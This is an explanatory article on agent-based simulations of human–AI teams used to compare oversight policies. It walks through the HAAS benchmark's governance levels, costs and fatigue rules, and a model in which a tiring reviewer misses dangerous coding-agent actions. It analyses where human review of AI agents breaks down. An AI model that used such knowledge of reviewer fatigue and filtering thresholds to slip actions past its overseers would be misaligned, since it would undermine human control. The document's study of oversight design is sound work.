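# Agent-based simulation of human–AI teams: what it can and cannot tell organisations about oversight policies

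## What these simulations are and why organisations use them

Agent-based simulation uses a computer to model individual actors that follow rules, and runs them together to show how the whole group behaves. Researchers have used it to study traffic, crowds, stock markets and firms. In 2026 several groups applied simulation to a newer problem, the oversight of AI agents. These agents are software, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks with some independence. A company that gives them work needs an *oversight policy*, a set of rules for what the AI may do alone, what a person must check and what people should keep doing themselves. Simulation lets the organisation test different policies on a model of the workplace before imposing any of them on its staff.

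The word "agent" is ambiguous here because it means both the simulated individuals and the AI software. To avoid confusion, Herbold (2026) sensibly calls the simulated individuals "actors" in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*.

*Agent-Based Modeling* (Bonabeau, 2002) illustrates the method with a party game in which each person in a room randomly picks two others, A and B. If everyone tries to keep A between themselves and B, people mill about with no visible pattern. If everyone tries to stand between A and B, the whole group clusters almost at once into a tight knot. The two rules look nearly alike, and few people would guess how different the results are without running them.

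### One reviewer, one week, two policies

Suppose an AI agent drafts 100 replies to customer complaints in a week, 20 a day, and ten of them contain a serious mistake. Under one oversight policy, an employee checks all 100. Under another, the AI sends 60 routine replies by itself and passes the employee the 40 that involve refunds or legal threats. Suppose eight of the ten mistakes are in those 40. *Escalation* means sending an AI's output or proposed action to a person for a decision.

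The reviewer gets tired, so suppose their chance of spotting a mistake is 90% in the first draft of the day, drops by two percentage points with each further draft, and recovers overnight. That is a very small *human-state model*, the equations that change a simulated person's fatigue, trust and skill as work goes on. The 90% and the two points are *parameters*, numbers the modeller sets before a run. The *horizon*, the simulated working time a run covers, is one week.

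When the reviewer checks all 20 drafts a day, they catch 71% of the mistakes on average and miss 2.9 in an average week. Under the selective policy they check eight a day and catch 83% of the mistakes in those drafts, but 3.4 get through each week, two of them in replies that nobody read. If each draft uses up four points of the reviewer's attention instead of two, the selective policy lets fewer mistakes through than checking everything.

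| | Check all 100 | Check 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Review time, at six minutes a draft | 10 hours | 4 hours |
| Mistakes sent, two-point fatigue | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Mistakes sent, four-point fatigue | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Cost, two-point fatigue (€50 per review hour, €200 per mistake sent) | €1,080 | €872 |

The last row uses a different *objective*, the measure by which the simulation ranks policies. When the objective is cost, the selective policy ranks first even with the milder fatigue.

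All these figures are averages. In each run, the program randomly determines which drafts contain mistakes and whether the reviewer notices each one. The *seed* is the starting value for these random numbers, and changing it gives a different run of the same model. Modellers run the model with many seeds to separate the effect of a policy from luck. *HAAS* (Pelechano, Mestre and colleagues, 2026), a simulation benchmark for dividing software and factory work between a person and an AI, used 30 seeds for its main comparisons.

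A fuller model would also let the reviewer's trust, reliance and skill change over time. *Trust* is the reviewer's attitude towards the AI, and *reliance* is whether they accept, check or reject its output. A reviewer who thinks poorly of the AI can still accept its drafts without checking them late on a Friday. *Deskilling*, the loss of a person's unaided ability because an AI does the work, develops over months. An employee who has not written a difficult reply for months may no longer recognise a bad one.

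The two-point drop in the example is invented. *Calibration* would replace it with a figure estimated from data about actual reviewers. *Validation* would then test the model's output against real observations not used to build it. *Sensitivity analysis* means changing the assumptions systematically to see whether the conclusion changes. Raising the drop from two points to four was a crude version of this, and it did change the conclusion.

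### Ways of sharing a task

The complaints office used only two ways of dividing the work. Pelechano and colleagues distinguish five, which they call *collaboration modes*.

| Mode | Who does what | In the complaints office |
|---|---|---|
| Human-Only | The person works alone | The employee writes the reply |
| Copilot | The person leads and the AI assists | The employee writes, the AI suggests wording |
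| Peer | Both contribute about equally and neither leads | The AI works out the refund while the employee writes the letter |
| Supervised | The AI leads and a person validates the result before it takes effect | The AI drafts, the employee approves |
| Autonomous | The AI works alone | The AI drafts and sends |

An oversight policy sets in advance which mode applies to each task and under what conditions. In *HAAS* it is an ordered list of if-then rules, and the first matching rule applies. One sample rule reserves regulatory reviews for people. If no specific rule matches, a ceiling limits which modes are allowed. A ceiling of Supervised, for instance, permits every mode except Autonomous. The rules can also depend on the worker's state. Another sample rule hands the task entirely to the AI once the person's fatigue passes 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pelechano and colleagues mark this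 rule as an exception for an incapacitated operator, but it is still uncomfortable because it removes the human check when the person is in the worst condition.

A working policy needs more detail than that. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) starts from the decision that turns proposed work into an outside effect, such as releasing software or contacting a customer. A named person or role must be responsible for that decision, or no one will have the final say on an escalation. The organisation should also list what the reviewer has to establish before accepting the work. A percentage alone is not enough, because "escalate 40%" gives the one reviewer 40 drafts in the example above but 4,000 if the AI writes 10,000.

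### Where the approach comes from

The question of how to divide work between people and machines is much older than language models. In 1951, ten psychologists drew up a research plan for American air traffic control. In their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, edited by Paul Fitts (1951), they asked, "What should men do and what should machines do?" The report became famous for its answer, a list of eleven statements that de Winter and Dodou (2011) reprint in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. The group judged people better at detecting faint signals, perceiving patterns, improvising, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement, and machines better at speed, force, repetition, deduction and doing many things at once. It also judged people better at storing large amounts of information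 for long periods, which shows how such lists age. The group expected this, and warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future".

In the foreword to the same report, Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind it, singled out one view as open to dispute. This was the view that people are extremely poor monitors of machines, and that machines might do the monitoring instead. Viteles thought research could settle the point.

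Read literally, the Fitts list assigns each task to either the human or the machine. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank later replaced this with a scale of ten levels of automation, from full human control to full computer control. At some levels in between, the computer acts only if the person approves, or acts unless the person objects within a limited time. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens added a second dimension in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000) by separating four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can be highly automated at one stage and barely at another. The complaints AI, for example, might sort the mail without help but need a signature to pay a refund. The three researchers also observed that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", which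 is the reason to include a changing human in the simulation.

De Winter and Dodou point out that the Fitts list ignores fatigue, motivation, learning and differences between individuals, among other things. Human-state models include some of these factors, but adding variables does not make a model more credible. De Winter and Dodou criticise many of the list's more detailed successors for having limited validity and being tested only in the laboratory.

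Computer models of whole organisations developed separately. In 1972 Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, a simulation in which problems, possible solutions, participants and occasions for a decision move through an organisation largely independently. Whether a problem gets solved depends heavily on which of these happen to come together at the same time, and many decisions in the model resolve no problems. March's 1991 paper, *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated people who learn an organisation's shared beliefs while the organisation updates those beliefs from the people whose own are more accurate. Slow learners helped the organisation, because when everyone adopted the official view quickly, it lost the differing opinions it could have learned from and ended up knowing less. Later work, such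 as Stanford's Virtual Design Team, applied simulation to real engineering projects.

### Why simulate before trying it

A live trial of an oversight policy takes a long time, especially if the concern is loss of skill, which may take months to appear. It can also be expensive, because the trial reveals that a policy lets serious mistakes through only when they happen. Bonabeau describes how the NASDAQ stock exchange handled a comparable risk in the late 1990s, when it was about to shrink the smallest step by which a share price could move. An agent-based model of investors and dealers suggested that the change could widen the gap between buying and selling prices, which market professionals had expected to narrow. The exchange learned of this risk without experimenting on the real market.

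Comparing policies on the same staff is harder still. An employee who spent March approving AI drafts brings those habits into April's trial of a different rule. Splitting the staff into two groups helps, but then the groups differ. A simulation can rerun the identical week, with the same mistakes in the same drafts, and change only the policy. It can also test far more situations. Herbold searched for the cheapest mix of developers and AI agents in 432 scenarios, which no software company could try out. Almutairi, Belcher and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents*, add that access to real teams is hard to get and that ethics limit what researchers may do to them.

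A manager cannot look up the answer either. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual argument or controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. Adding a human reviewer, which looks like the safe default, has a mixed record. Pelechano and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which combinations of people and AI often did worse than the better of the two alone.

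A simulation shows the consequences of its assumptions. The complaints office calculation included no information about real reviewers, so its results provide none. Pelechano and colleagues present their results as comparisons under explicit assumptions, not as forecasts for any particular organisation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which simulates AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator and consumers, goes further, acknowledging that some of its outcomes are partly defined by the model's structure. It uses the simulation to generate hypotheses for others to test.

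This is less than a manager might hope for, but it is still useful. *Bridging material culture networks and social networks in archaeology* says such models are useful because they force researchers to state assumptions that a narrative can leave vague. A manager who believes that more checking is always safer has to write down how fast reviewers tire, and a colleague can then dispute the number.

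### Three designs, and a fourth thing that resembles them

The simulations differ most in how they represent the human. *HAAS* and Herbold's model use a set of equations, which makes them easy to run and repeat and lets critics see the assumptions. Equations can also oversimplify people. Herbold's model treats developers only as a supply of working time. AI agents in five of eight roles need supervision, which uses up developers' hours, as do escalations, and the developers write code in the time that remains. *HAAS* models only one person and one AI. Both models fit the term "agent-based" loosely, though they share the logic of that approach. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), which simulates review arrangements in organisations of people and AI agents, also uses made-up figures for tasks, actors and costs.

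A language model can instead play the person, producing a *simulated employee* whose behaviour comes from text generation rather than a formula. Almutairi and colleagues built a system in which the user describes a team in ordinary language, including personalities and backstories, and the members then move around a map, talk and make decisions. They argue that hard-coded rules oversimplify how teams adapt. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) proposes replicas of actual employees, updated with data such as their calendars, that a company could use to rehearse introducing an AI tool. The behaviour is richer than a formula can produce, but the assumptions behind it come from the language model's training, so nobody can list them or change one at a time.

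The third design keeps real people and simulates only the task. In 1951, Fitts called for laboratories that could manipulate an entire traffic-control system, including its human operators, with a workload that the experimenter could repeat exactly. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a more recent method in which researchers disturb a team of people and machines in a simulated setting and measure how each part behaves before, during and after. Real participants tire and lose trust, so researchers don't have to model these effects with equations. But such studies are slow and expensive, and an afternoon in a laboratory cannot show how a year of approving drafts affects someone.

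Tests of an AI agent's own ability can look very similar to these simulations because they may also take place in a simulated workplace. In *OccuBench* (2026), a language model simulates the surroundings, such as an emergency department's room list, while an AI agent attempts a professional task. *MiniCorp* (2026) staffs an entire simulated firm with AI agents, which pass most of their work to one another, but the agents themselves are being tested and do not stand in for human employees. Neither test simulates reviewer fatigue, so neither can rank oversight policies. *READY or Not* (2026) evaluates people and AI together, reporting the reliability, oversight burden and running cost of a particular arrangement of the two.

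The difference matters in practice. The National Academies describe an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about as accurate as human specialists under controlled conditions. It proved unusable in clinics in Thailand because of factors in the working environment that researchers discovered only when they went there.

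## How an oversight rule becomes a score

*HAAS*, by Pelechano and colleagues, simulates one person and one AI working together in either a software team or a factory. A standard run lasts eight cycles. In software, a cycle is a sprint, the short period by which many teams plan their work. The program takes one subtask at a time and decides how the person and the AI will share it. At the end, it reports the total cost, and that cost determines which oversight policy ranks first.

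The benchmark's catalogue has 50 subtasks, half from each domain. One is boilerplate generation, which means writing standard code that hardly varies from one project to the next. This work is dull and an obvious candidate for an AI, so it is a good example to follow through the benchmark.

### Five ratings and a formula

Pelechano and colleagues rate every subtask from 0 to 1 on five properties. Repetitiveness is how mechanical the work is, and technical depth is how much expertise it takes. Creativity is the need for new ideas, ambiguity is how unclear the requirements are, and human interaction covers talking, negotiating and empathy. A weighted sum turns the five ratings into one number, the *AI affinity*, which expresses how well the subtask suits an AI:

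AI affinity = 0.35 × repetitiveness + 0.25 × technical depth + 0.20 × (1 − creativity) + 0.10 × (1 − ambiguity) + 0.10 × (1 − human interaction)

For boilerplate generation the sum works out like this:

| Property | Rating | Value in the formula | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitiveness | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.315 |
| Technical depth | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| Creativity | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.180 |
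| Ambiguity | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Human interaction | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| **AI affinity** | | | | **0.755, or 0.76** |

Tasks that score 0.70 or higher count as suited to the AI, and those below 0.45 as suited to a person. Interviewing the people who will use or pay for the software scores 0.23.

The weights come from a reading of research on automation, and nobody has yet tested the five ratings in the field. The most debatable choice is to count technical depth in the AI's favour. Root-cause analysis, the search for the underlying reason a program fails, has an affinity of 0.39, and more than half of that comes from its being technically demanding. If technical depth counted in the person's favour instead, with the same weight, root-cause analysis would drop to 0.22 and boilerplate would rise to 0.86. When Pelechano and colleagues raised and lowered each weight by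 30%, the ranking of strategies stayed the same, but a change of that size cannot reverse which side a weight favours. They advise organisations doing safety-critical work to treat the weight on technical depth as only a starting point.

One of the simpler strategies in the benchmark chooses modes by affinity, and the main one learns directly from the five ratings. Both can choose only among the modes that the oversight policy permits. A high affinity therefore does not guarantee that the AI gets the subtask.

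### The rules come first

The oversight policy in *HAAS* combines rules for particular tasks with a general ceiling, which Pelechano and colleagues call the *autonomy cap*. When the cap applies, the AI may not work alone.

Either of two conditions triggers the cap. The first is a high risk score, which the program computes from how complex and how critical the subtask is. The second is a low *autonomy budget*:

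autonomy budget = 0.45 × experience + 0.25 × process maturity + 0.30 × (1 − risk)

The five governance levels, L0 to L4, tighten both thresholds step by step and add rules for particular tasks at the top.

| Level | Cap applies if risk is at least | or if budget is below | Added rules in software | Added rules in manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, none | – | – | – | – |
| L1, light | 0.72 | 0.45 | – | – |
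| L2, moderate | 0.62 | 0.58 | – | – |
| L3, strong | 0.52 | 0.68 | Supervised mode for architecture design, code review and debugging | Supervised mode for quality inspection, predictive maintenance, process programming and process optimisation |
| L4, very strong | 0.40 | 0.78 | The person alone does requirements analysis and architecture design; Supervised mode for testing and refactoring too | The person alone does safety supervision; Supervised mode for assembly too |

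Suppose boilerplate generation has a risk score of 0.30, and experience and process maturity are both 0.60. The budget is then 0.27 + 0.15 + 0.21 = 0.63. At L1 and L2 the AI may write the code alone. At L3 it may not, because the required budget is 0.68, even though the risk is far below the threshold of 0.52. At L4 the same organisation could not let the AI do anything alone unless a specific rule allowed it, because even a subtask with no risk would have a budget of only 0.72. Experience and maturity make up 70% of the budget, so at the stricter levels the cap mainly restricts inexperienced organisations rather than risky tasks.

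The program applies these rules before it uses anything it has learned, so a long record of good results from Autonomous mode cannot override the cap. The drawback is that the program learns nothing about a mode the rules never let it try.

### How the program learns which mode to pick

If several modes remain, *HAAS* chooses among them with a *contextual bandit*. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts and has to find the good ones by playing. "Contextual" means that before each play, the gambler sees information that may help predict the payout.

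*HAAS* uses LinUCB, a contextual-bandit algorithm that Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) developed in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* to choose stories for Yahoo's front page. The program uses data about the reader and the available stories to choose one story, records whether the reader clicks, and updates its estimates. It gets no data on whether the reader would have clicked on a different story. Always showing the story with the best record would prevent the program from discovering a better one, but experimenting too much loses clicks.

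LinUCB deals with this by adding a bonus for uncertainty. It predicts each option's payoff as a weighted sum of the known features, adds the bonus, and picks the option with the highest total. In *HAAS*, the options are the collaboration modes, the features are the five ratings, and a reward replaces the click.

Suppose the program predicts a reward of 0.68 if the AI writes the boilerplate under supervision, with an uncertainty of 0.02, and 0.66 if the AI works alone, with an uncertainty of 0.10 because the program has rarely tried that. *HAAS* multiplies each uncertainty by 0.8 and adds the result to the predicted reward. The totals are 0.696 and 0.740, so the program chooses Autonomous mode. If the prediction is right and the uncertainty falls to 0.02, the total for Autonomous drops to 0.676 and the program goes back to Supervised.

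Li and colleagues had more than 33 million recorded events, and their method got 12.5% more clicks than a bandit that ignored the context. The learner in *HAAS* has much less data. It follows a fixed rule of thumb for the first three cycles to collect experience, which leaves five cycles of a standard run to use what it has learned.

A deeper difference is that *HAAS* always involves the same person, who carries fatigue from one subtask to the next, whereas one newspaper reader's click does not tire the next reader. The bandit that assigns work under the policies credits each choice only with the reward that immediately follows, so it cannot plan to spare the person now for a difficult job later. Pelechano and colleagues considered full reinforcement learning, which can plan ahead, but decided that it went beyond what the benchmark was meant to estimate.

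### What happens when the two start work

The chosen mode determines how much of the subtask the person and the AI each do. In Supervised mode, the person's share grows with the ambiguity of the work and the human interaction it involves. It shrinks once fatigue passes 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, but cannot fall below 10%. For boilerplate, the formula gives less than 3%, so the person does the minimum 10%. Root-cause analysis needs far more judgement, and L3 requires supervision for this kind of debugging, but a rested person still does only 20% of the work. At a fatigue of 0.85, that share falls to 10%.

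The program draws a quality score at random, without the person or the AI writing any code. The average score depends on the five ratings, and the spread is wider for the person than for the AI. The time is a fixed fraction of the subtask's standard duration, adjusted for complexity. The cost is that time multiplied by an hourly price, which in software is €50 for the person and €2 for the AI, and in manufacturing €32 and €8. When the two share a subtask, the program blends their quality scores, adds a bonus for shared work, and lets part of their time overlap.

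A supervisor in *HAAS* contributes a share of the labour and of the quality score, whereas the reviewer in the complaints office either spotted a mistake or missed it. The benchmark reports measures such as escaped defects in software and safety incidents in manufacturing, but it calculates cost only from hours and prices. If a supervisor prevented an expensive accident, the cost figure would include the supervisor's wages but not the money saved by preventing the accident.

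After each subtask the program updates the person's fatigue, trust and skill, and the new values feed into the next decision.

### A reward for the learner and a price for the ranking

The learner receives one number for each subtask:

reward = 0.30 × quality + 0.20 × (1 − time) + 0.10 × (1 − cost) + 0.40 × well-being

Time and cost are each scaled from 0 to 1. Well-being starts at 1 and loses points for fatigue, monotony, loss of skill and exclusion from interesting work. It gains a little when sharing a task reduces the person's fatigue. Fatigue has a weight of 0.35 within well-being, so it accounts for 0.14 of the whole reward, which is more than cost does.

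Suppose the AI could write the boilerplate alone or under supervision, with these results:

| | Weight | AI alone | AI supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 − time | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 1 − cost | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Well-being | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| **Reward** | | **0.665** | **0.685** |

Supervision costs three times as much in this example (0.15 against 0.05) and is slower. Its reward is still higher because the person is better off, perhaps from having a less monotonous day.

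But Pelechano and colleagues rank the governance levels by cost per feature in software and cost per batch in manufacturing, not by this reward. Both figures are the cost of a cycle divided by four. The winning policy is therefore the one under which the learner spends the least, although money has a weight of only one tenth in its reward.

### What the five levels cost

Pelechano and colleagues present their results as comparisons rather than forecasts because the inputs are assumptions. The team chose default values for the person's fatigue, trust and skill to be plausible given earlier research, and the prices and quality scores do not come from any particular firm. They call L2 the "calibrated" level, meaning that they searched for settings that make the simulator behave coherently. They used no data from real workers in that search.

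The main comparison used the standard scenario in each domain, with 30 seeds:

| Level | Software: cost per feature | Software: AI alone / supervised | Manufacturing: cost per batch | Manufacturing: AI alone / supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | €161 | 56% / 17% | €147 | 40% / 18% |
| L1 | €162 | 55% / 17% | €145 | 39% / 22% |
| L2 | €185 | 23% / 54% | €151 | 15% / 53% |
| L3 | €199 | 0% / 88% | €139 | 3% / 83% |
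| L4 | €244 | 0% / 70% | €145 | 3% / 81% |

The percentages are shares of all subtasks. The rest went to the modes in which the person works alone, leads, or does half.

In software, the losses grow as the rules get stricter. L1 changes little because its cap applies to fewer than 1% of subtasks. At L2 the cap applies to 39%, and most of the work that the AI had been doing alone moves to Supervised mode. The largest increase in losses is from L3 to L4, which requires the person to do all the requirements analysis and architecture design without help. At L4 the person does 41% of the work, up from 23% at L0, and average fatigue is 0.96, up from 0.76 at L3. Quality falls from 0.50 at L0 to 0.41 at L4.

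In manufacturing, L3 is cheaper than having no rules, and the operator's fatigue is also lower, at 0.84 instead of 0.93. Pelechano and colleagues explain this as a buffering effect, in which supervised work takes some of the load off the operator.

The figures for the modes show how that can happen. Between L0 and L3, Autonomous work in manufacturing fell by 37 percentage points, but Supervised work rose by 65. The other 28 points came from modes in which the person had been working alone, leading, or doing half. L3 required supervision for jobs such as quality inspection and predictive maintenance, and *HAAS* defines supervised work as work in which the AI does most of the job. L3 therefore took some work from the AI and some from the person, and the person's overall share rose only from 33.5% to 34%. In software, 16 points came from the person's side, which was not enough to offset the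 cost of a supervisor at €50 an hour for the 56 points of work that had been autonomous.

At least part of the saving in the manufacturing simulation came from a rule that made the operator hand over work to the AI. A factory manager could easily misread the result as evidence that closer human checking pays for itself. A factory whose AI already does all its quality inspection alone would not get this saving from L3, because it would only be adding a supervisor.

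### Eight scenarios and a longer run

Pelechano and colleagues then repeated the comparison in all eight of their scenarios, with ten seeds for each. L0 and L3 won four each.

| Cheapest level | Software | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Standard Sprint, Maintenance, Deadline Crunch | New Product Ramp-Up |
| L3 | High Complexity | Standard Production, Quality Crisis, Scheduled Stop |

They conclude that the best level of control depends on the work. This pattern is plausible. High Complexity, for example, involves a lot of architecture work, where they assume human expertise counts for more. Neither the moderate levels nor L4 ever came first.

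It is unclear how firm the pattern is, though, because the team gives only the cost at the winning level for each scenario, not at the other four, so L3's lead in Quality Crisis could be €1 or €30. Some of these figures also conflict with another table in the paper.

A longer horizon changed the order again. With 16 cycles instead of eight, and 30 seeds, L2 became cheaper than L0 in both standard scenarios:

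| | L0, 8 cycles | L2, 8 cycles | L0, 16 cycles | L2, 16 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, cost per feature | €161 | €185 | €159 | €157 |
| Manufacturing, cost per batch | €147 | €151 | €136 | €130 |

In software, doubling the horizon cut the cost of L2 by 15% and the cost of L0 by about 1%. Pelechano and colleagues take this to mean that part of the early cost of governance is friction while the program learns which permitted modes work best. That fits the design, because the fixed rule of thumb governs three cycles whatever the horizon, so the program has 13 cycles to use its experience in the longer run instead of five. Fatigue under L2 in software was also lower in the longer run, at 0.61 instead of 0.74.

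The reversal in software is small, €2.37 on a feature that costs about €157. The team ran only L0, L2 and L4 for 16 cycles, so the comparison leaves out L3, which came first in manufacturing at eight cycles. At 16 cycles, L4 was the most expensive of the three in both domains, at €230 per software feature and €139 per manufacturing batch, although at eight cycles it had been the cheapest of them in manufacturing.

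The modeller chooses the horizon, and that choice can change which policy a manager adopts. With the same program, staff, prices and tasks, a software manager who looked at the eight-cycle run would drop the rules, while one who looked at the 16-cycle run would keep a moderate set.

### Why the AI working alone is always cheapest

The benchmark also includes fixed strategies for comparison. The one that gives every subtask to the AI was the cheapest in all eight scenarios, at €32 to €83 per feature or batch. Every arrangement that involved the person cost at least €100.

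The inputs make this result almost unavoidable. In the standard scenarios they work out as follows:

| | Software | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per cycle, person alone | 42.1 | 40.2 |
| Hours per cycle, AI alone | 16.6 | 17.4 |
| Price per hour, person / AI | €50 / €2 | €32 / €8 |
| Quality, person alone / AI alone | 0.17 / 0.51 | 0.23 / 0.50 |
| Cost per cycle, person alone | €2,106 | €1,265 |
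| Cost per cycle, AI alone | €155 | €260 |
| Cost per cycle, learner at L0 | €646 | €589 |

The simulated AI needs less than half the time, costs a fraction as much per hour and does better work. Every minute the person spends on a subtask adds to the cost. Pelechano and colleagues attribute the AI's lead across all seeds to the large difference in cost between the two. The reported costs do not match the hours and rates, however. At €2 an hour, 16.6 hours come to €33, not the reported €155, and at €8 an hour, 17.4 hours come to €139, not €260. The researchers do not explain the difference. Correcting the costs downwards would make the AI even cheaper.

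In software, the learner at L0 spends four times as much as the strategy that always picks the AI, even though it has no rules to obey. One reason is that its reward includes the person's well-being and gives little weight to money. Another is that the learner is not very good yet. Pelechano and colleagues measure *regret*, the reward a strategy loses compared with giving each subtask entirely to the person or the AI, whichever would have earned more. Although regret is based on the learner's own reward, the learner's regret in software was 10.7, compared with 4.1 for the AI-only strategy.

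Sharing work can still raise quality slightly in this simulation. When the program used hindsight to choose the best-rewarded mode for every subtask, it reached a quality of 0.53 in software, compared with the AI's 0.51, and spent €274 per cycle.

Pelechano and colleagues do not recommend handing everything to the AI. They treat some human participation as a requirement the organisation has already set, for reasons of safety, law or keeping its people capable, and they treat the extra cost as the cost of meeting it. AI-only also failed the pass-or-fail checks they applied in manufacturing. Using the simulation to estimate the cost of human participation is reasonable, as long as the estimate is about right and the reader remembers that it leaves out the benefit. In software, AI-only saves roughly €123 per feature compared with the learner at L0. If the person's involvement prevented one serious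 mistake in every 20 features, that saving would disappear once such a mistake cost more than about €2,460, which is not a large sum for a fault in a payment system.

The price of the AI needs checking too, because a fixed price per hour implies that twice the money always buys twice as much AI work. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested this kind of assumption on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that human experts needed about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% improvement. The better AI agents, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, cost less than that per improvement at first, but then showed diminishing returns. METR's estimates of the budget at which people became better value ranged from zero to about $3,000, depending on the model. Two older models produced no real improvement at any budget.

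The contest was a hard optimisation problem that people had already worked on extensively, unlike boilerplate. A flat price may be fine for boilerplate, but it is less convincing for root-cause analysis or architecture design, where an AI can run for a long time without making progress. METR expects that, as agents improve, there will eventually be no point at which people become better value. For the models it tested in July 2026, though, no single hourly price would have described what the money bought.

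Even for routine software work, the right figure for the AI's cost is uncertain. The AI in *HAAS* does 42.1 hours of human work for €155, or about €3.70 for each human hour it replaces. In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the same kind of hourly cost in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, using METR's data on software tasks. At their most economical, the models he looked at cost between $0.40 and $40 for an hour of human work, compared with $120 for a human engineer. The cost rose steeply for the longest tasks they could complete half the time, reaching $350 for one model, OpenAI's o3.

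The upper figures are probably too high. Ord warns that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and could be several times too large. His method also divides a budget big enough for the most expensive tasks by the length of a more typical task, and the models are now old. But his figures for the most economical use alone differ by a factor of 100, and the €3.70 in *HAAS* lies inside that range. At the low end of the range, the AI-only strategy would win by even more. At $40, it would cost nearly as much as the person, who costs €50, and the ranking would depend on the quality of the work and the cost of mistakes, which the current objective leaves out.

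## Fatigue and the limits of human review

The harm from mistakes depends on how many a person catches, and someone who has been checking work for hours may catch fewer. A simulation of oversight therefore needs a rule for how fatigue builds up and how it affects the work. Modellers have chosen very different rules. *HAAS* counts hours, other simulations count decisions, and the fatigue models used by airlines and railways focus mostly on sleep.

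### Fatigue by the hour

Pelechano and colleagues calculate fatigue in *HAAS*, on its scale from 0 to 1, as follows:

after work: new fatigue = old fatigue + 0.07 × hours worked

after rest: new fatigue = old fatigue − 0.12 × hours rested

The program scales the increase in fatigue by the subtask's complexity. It also adds 0.015 each time the work switches between the person and the AI, up to 0.08 per cycle. Some fatigue, set at 0.18, remains after rest, so the worker never recovers completely within a session.

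At the base rate of 0.07 per hour, a fully rested worker's fatigue reaches 0.56 after an eight-hour day, 0.65 after a little more than nine hours, and the maximum of 1 after about 14. A supervisor starts to do less of the work once fatigue passes 0.65. An hour of rest makes up for about 1.7 hours of work, but the simulated software worker still ended up with an average fatigue above 0.73 at every governance level, which corresponds to more than ten hours of uninterrupted work.

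The rates are assumed defaults, like the benchmark's other settings for the person. To find out how much the rule matters, Pelechano and colleagues switched it off and ran the standard scenarios again at L2 with ten seeds:

| | Software, with fatigue | Software, without | Manufacturing, with fatigue | Manufacturing, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.456 | 0.512 | 0.451 | 0.516 |
| Fatigue | 0.833 | 0.059 | 0.886 | 0.072 |
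| Regret | 11.01 | 7.96 | 11.32 | 9.85 |
| Cost per cycle | €791 | €825 | €604 | €618 |

Quality rose by 12% in software and 14% in manufacturing, so the fatigue rule has a large effect on the results, though it is less clear how. The description of the quality score includes the task ratings and random variation but no penalty for fatigue, so the improvement may have come from a different choice of collaboration modes.

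Cost, by contrast, rose by 4% in software and 2% in manufacturing, probably because a person who never tires is given more of the work, at a much higher hourly price than the AI. Since the benchmark ranks policies by cost, a workforce that never tired would rank slightly below an exhausted one. The team ran this test only at L2, so it does not show whether the fatigue rule determines which governance level ranks first.

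### Fatigue by the decision

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who can overlook an individual mistake, unlike the supervisor in *HAAS*. The simulated workload consists of 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a software package or deploying a program to a test server. Turan deliberately picked mostly hard cases and labelled 42 of them safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 bad enough to block. The last two groups, 83 actions in total, count as dangerous.

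A filter decides which actions the reviewer sees. Simple rules score the clear cases for risk, and a language model scores the others from 0 to 100. Actions that score at or above a chosen threshold go to the reviewer, and the rest run unchecked. Lowering the threshold sends more actions to the reviewer.

The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action depends on how many actions they have already checked:

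r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

Here r is the chance of a catch, l is the position of the action in the reviewer's queue, and C is the reviewer's capacity. The formula has no term for rest. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 checks. The chance of a catch then falls by two percentage points with each further check, the same rate as in the complaints office, until it reaches 20% at the 65th check and stays there.

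Turan tried a range of thresholds with three capacities:

| Capacity C | Safest share to check | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when checking everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the simulation with C = 25, the safest policy sends the reviewer 80 of the 125 actions and lets 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending all 125 lets 57% through, because the additional checks wear the reviewer out. Turan states that this result follows from the assumed curve, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers.

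### A tired reviewer and a good filter

The result also depends on a second assumption, as a short calculation shows. Suppose C = 25 and the 83 dangerous actions are spread evenly through the queue.

If the reviewer checks all 125, the chance of a miss is zero for the first 25 actions. It climbs from 2% to 80% over the next 40 and stays at 80% for the last 60. Added up, these chances come to 16.4 + 48 = 64.4, and dividing by 125 gives an average of 52%. The reviewer therefore misses 52% of the danger. (Turan's own figure is 57%, which suggests that the dangerous actions came rather late in that queue.)

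Suppose a perfect filter sends the reviewer 80 actions, all dangerous. On average, the reviewer misses 28.4 of them, and the three remaining dangerous actions run without review. In total, 31.4 of the 83 dangerous actions, or 38%, get through.

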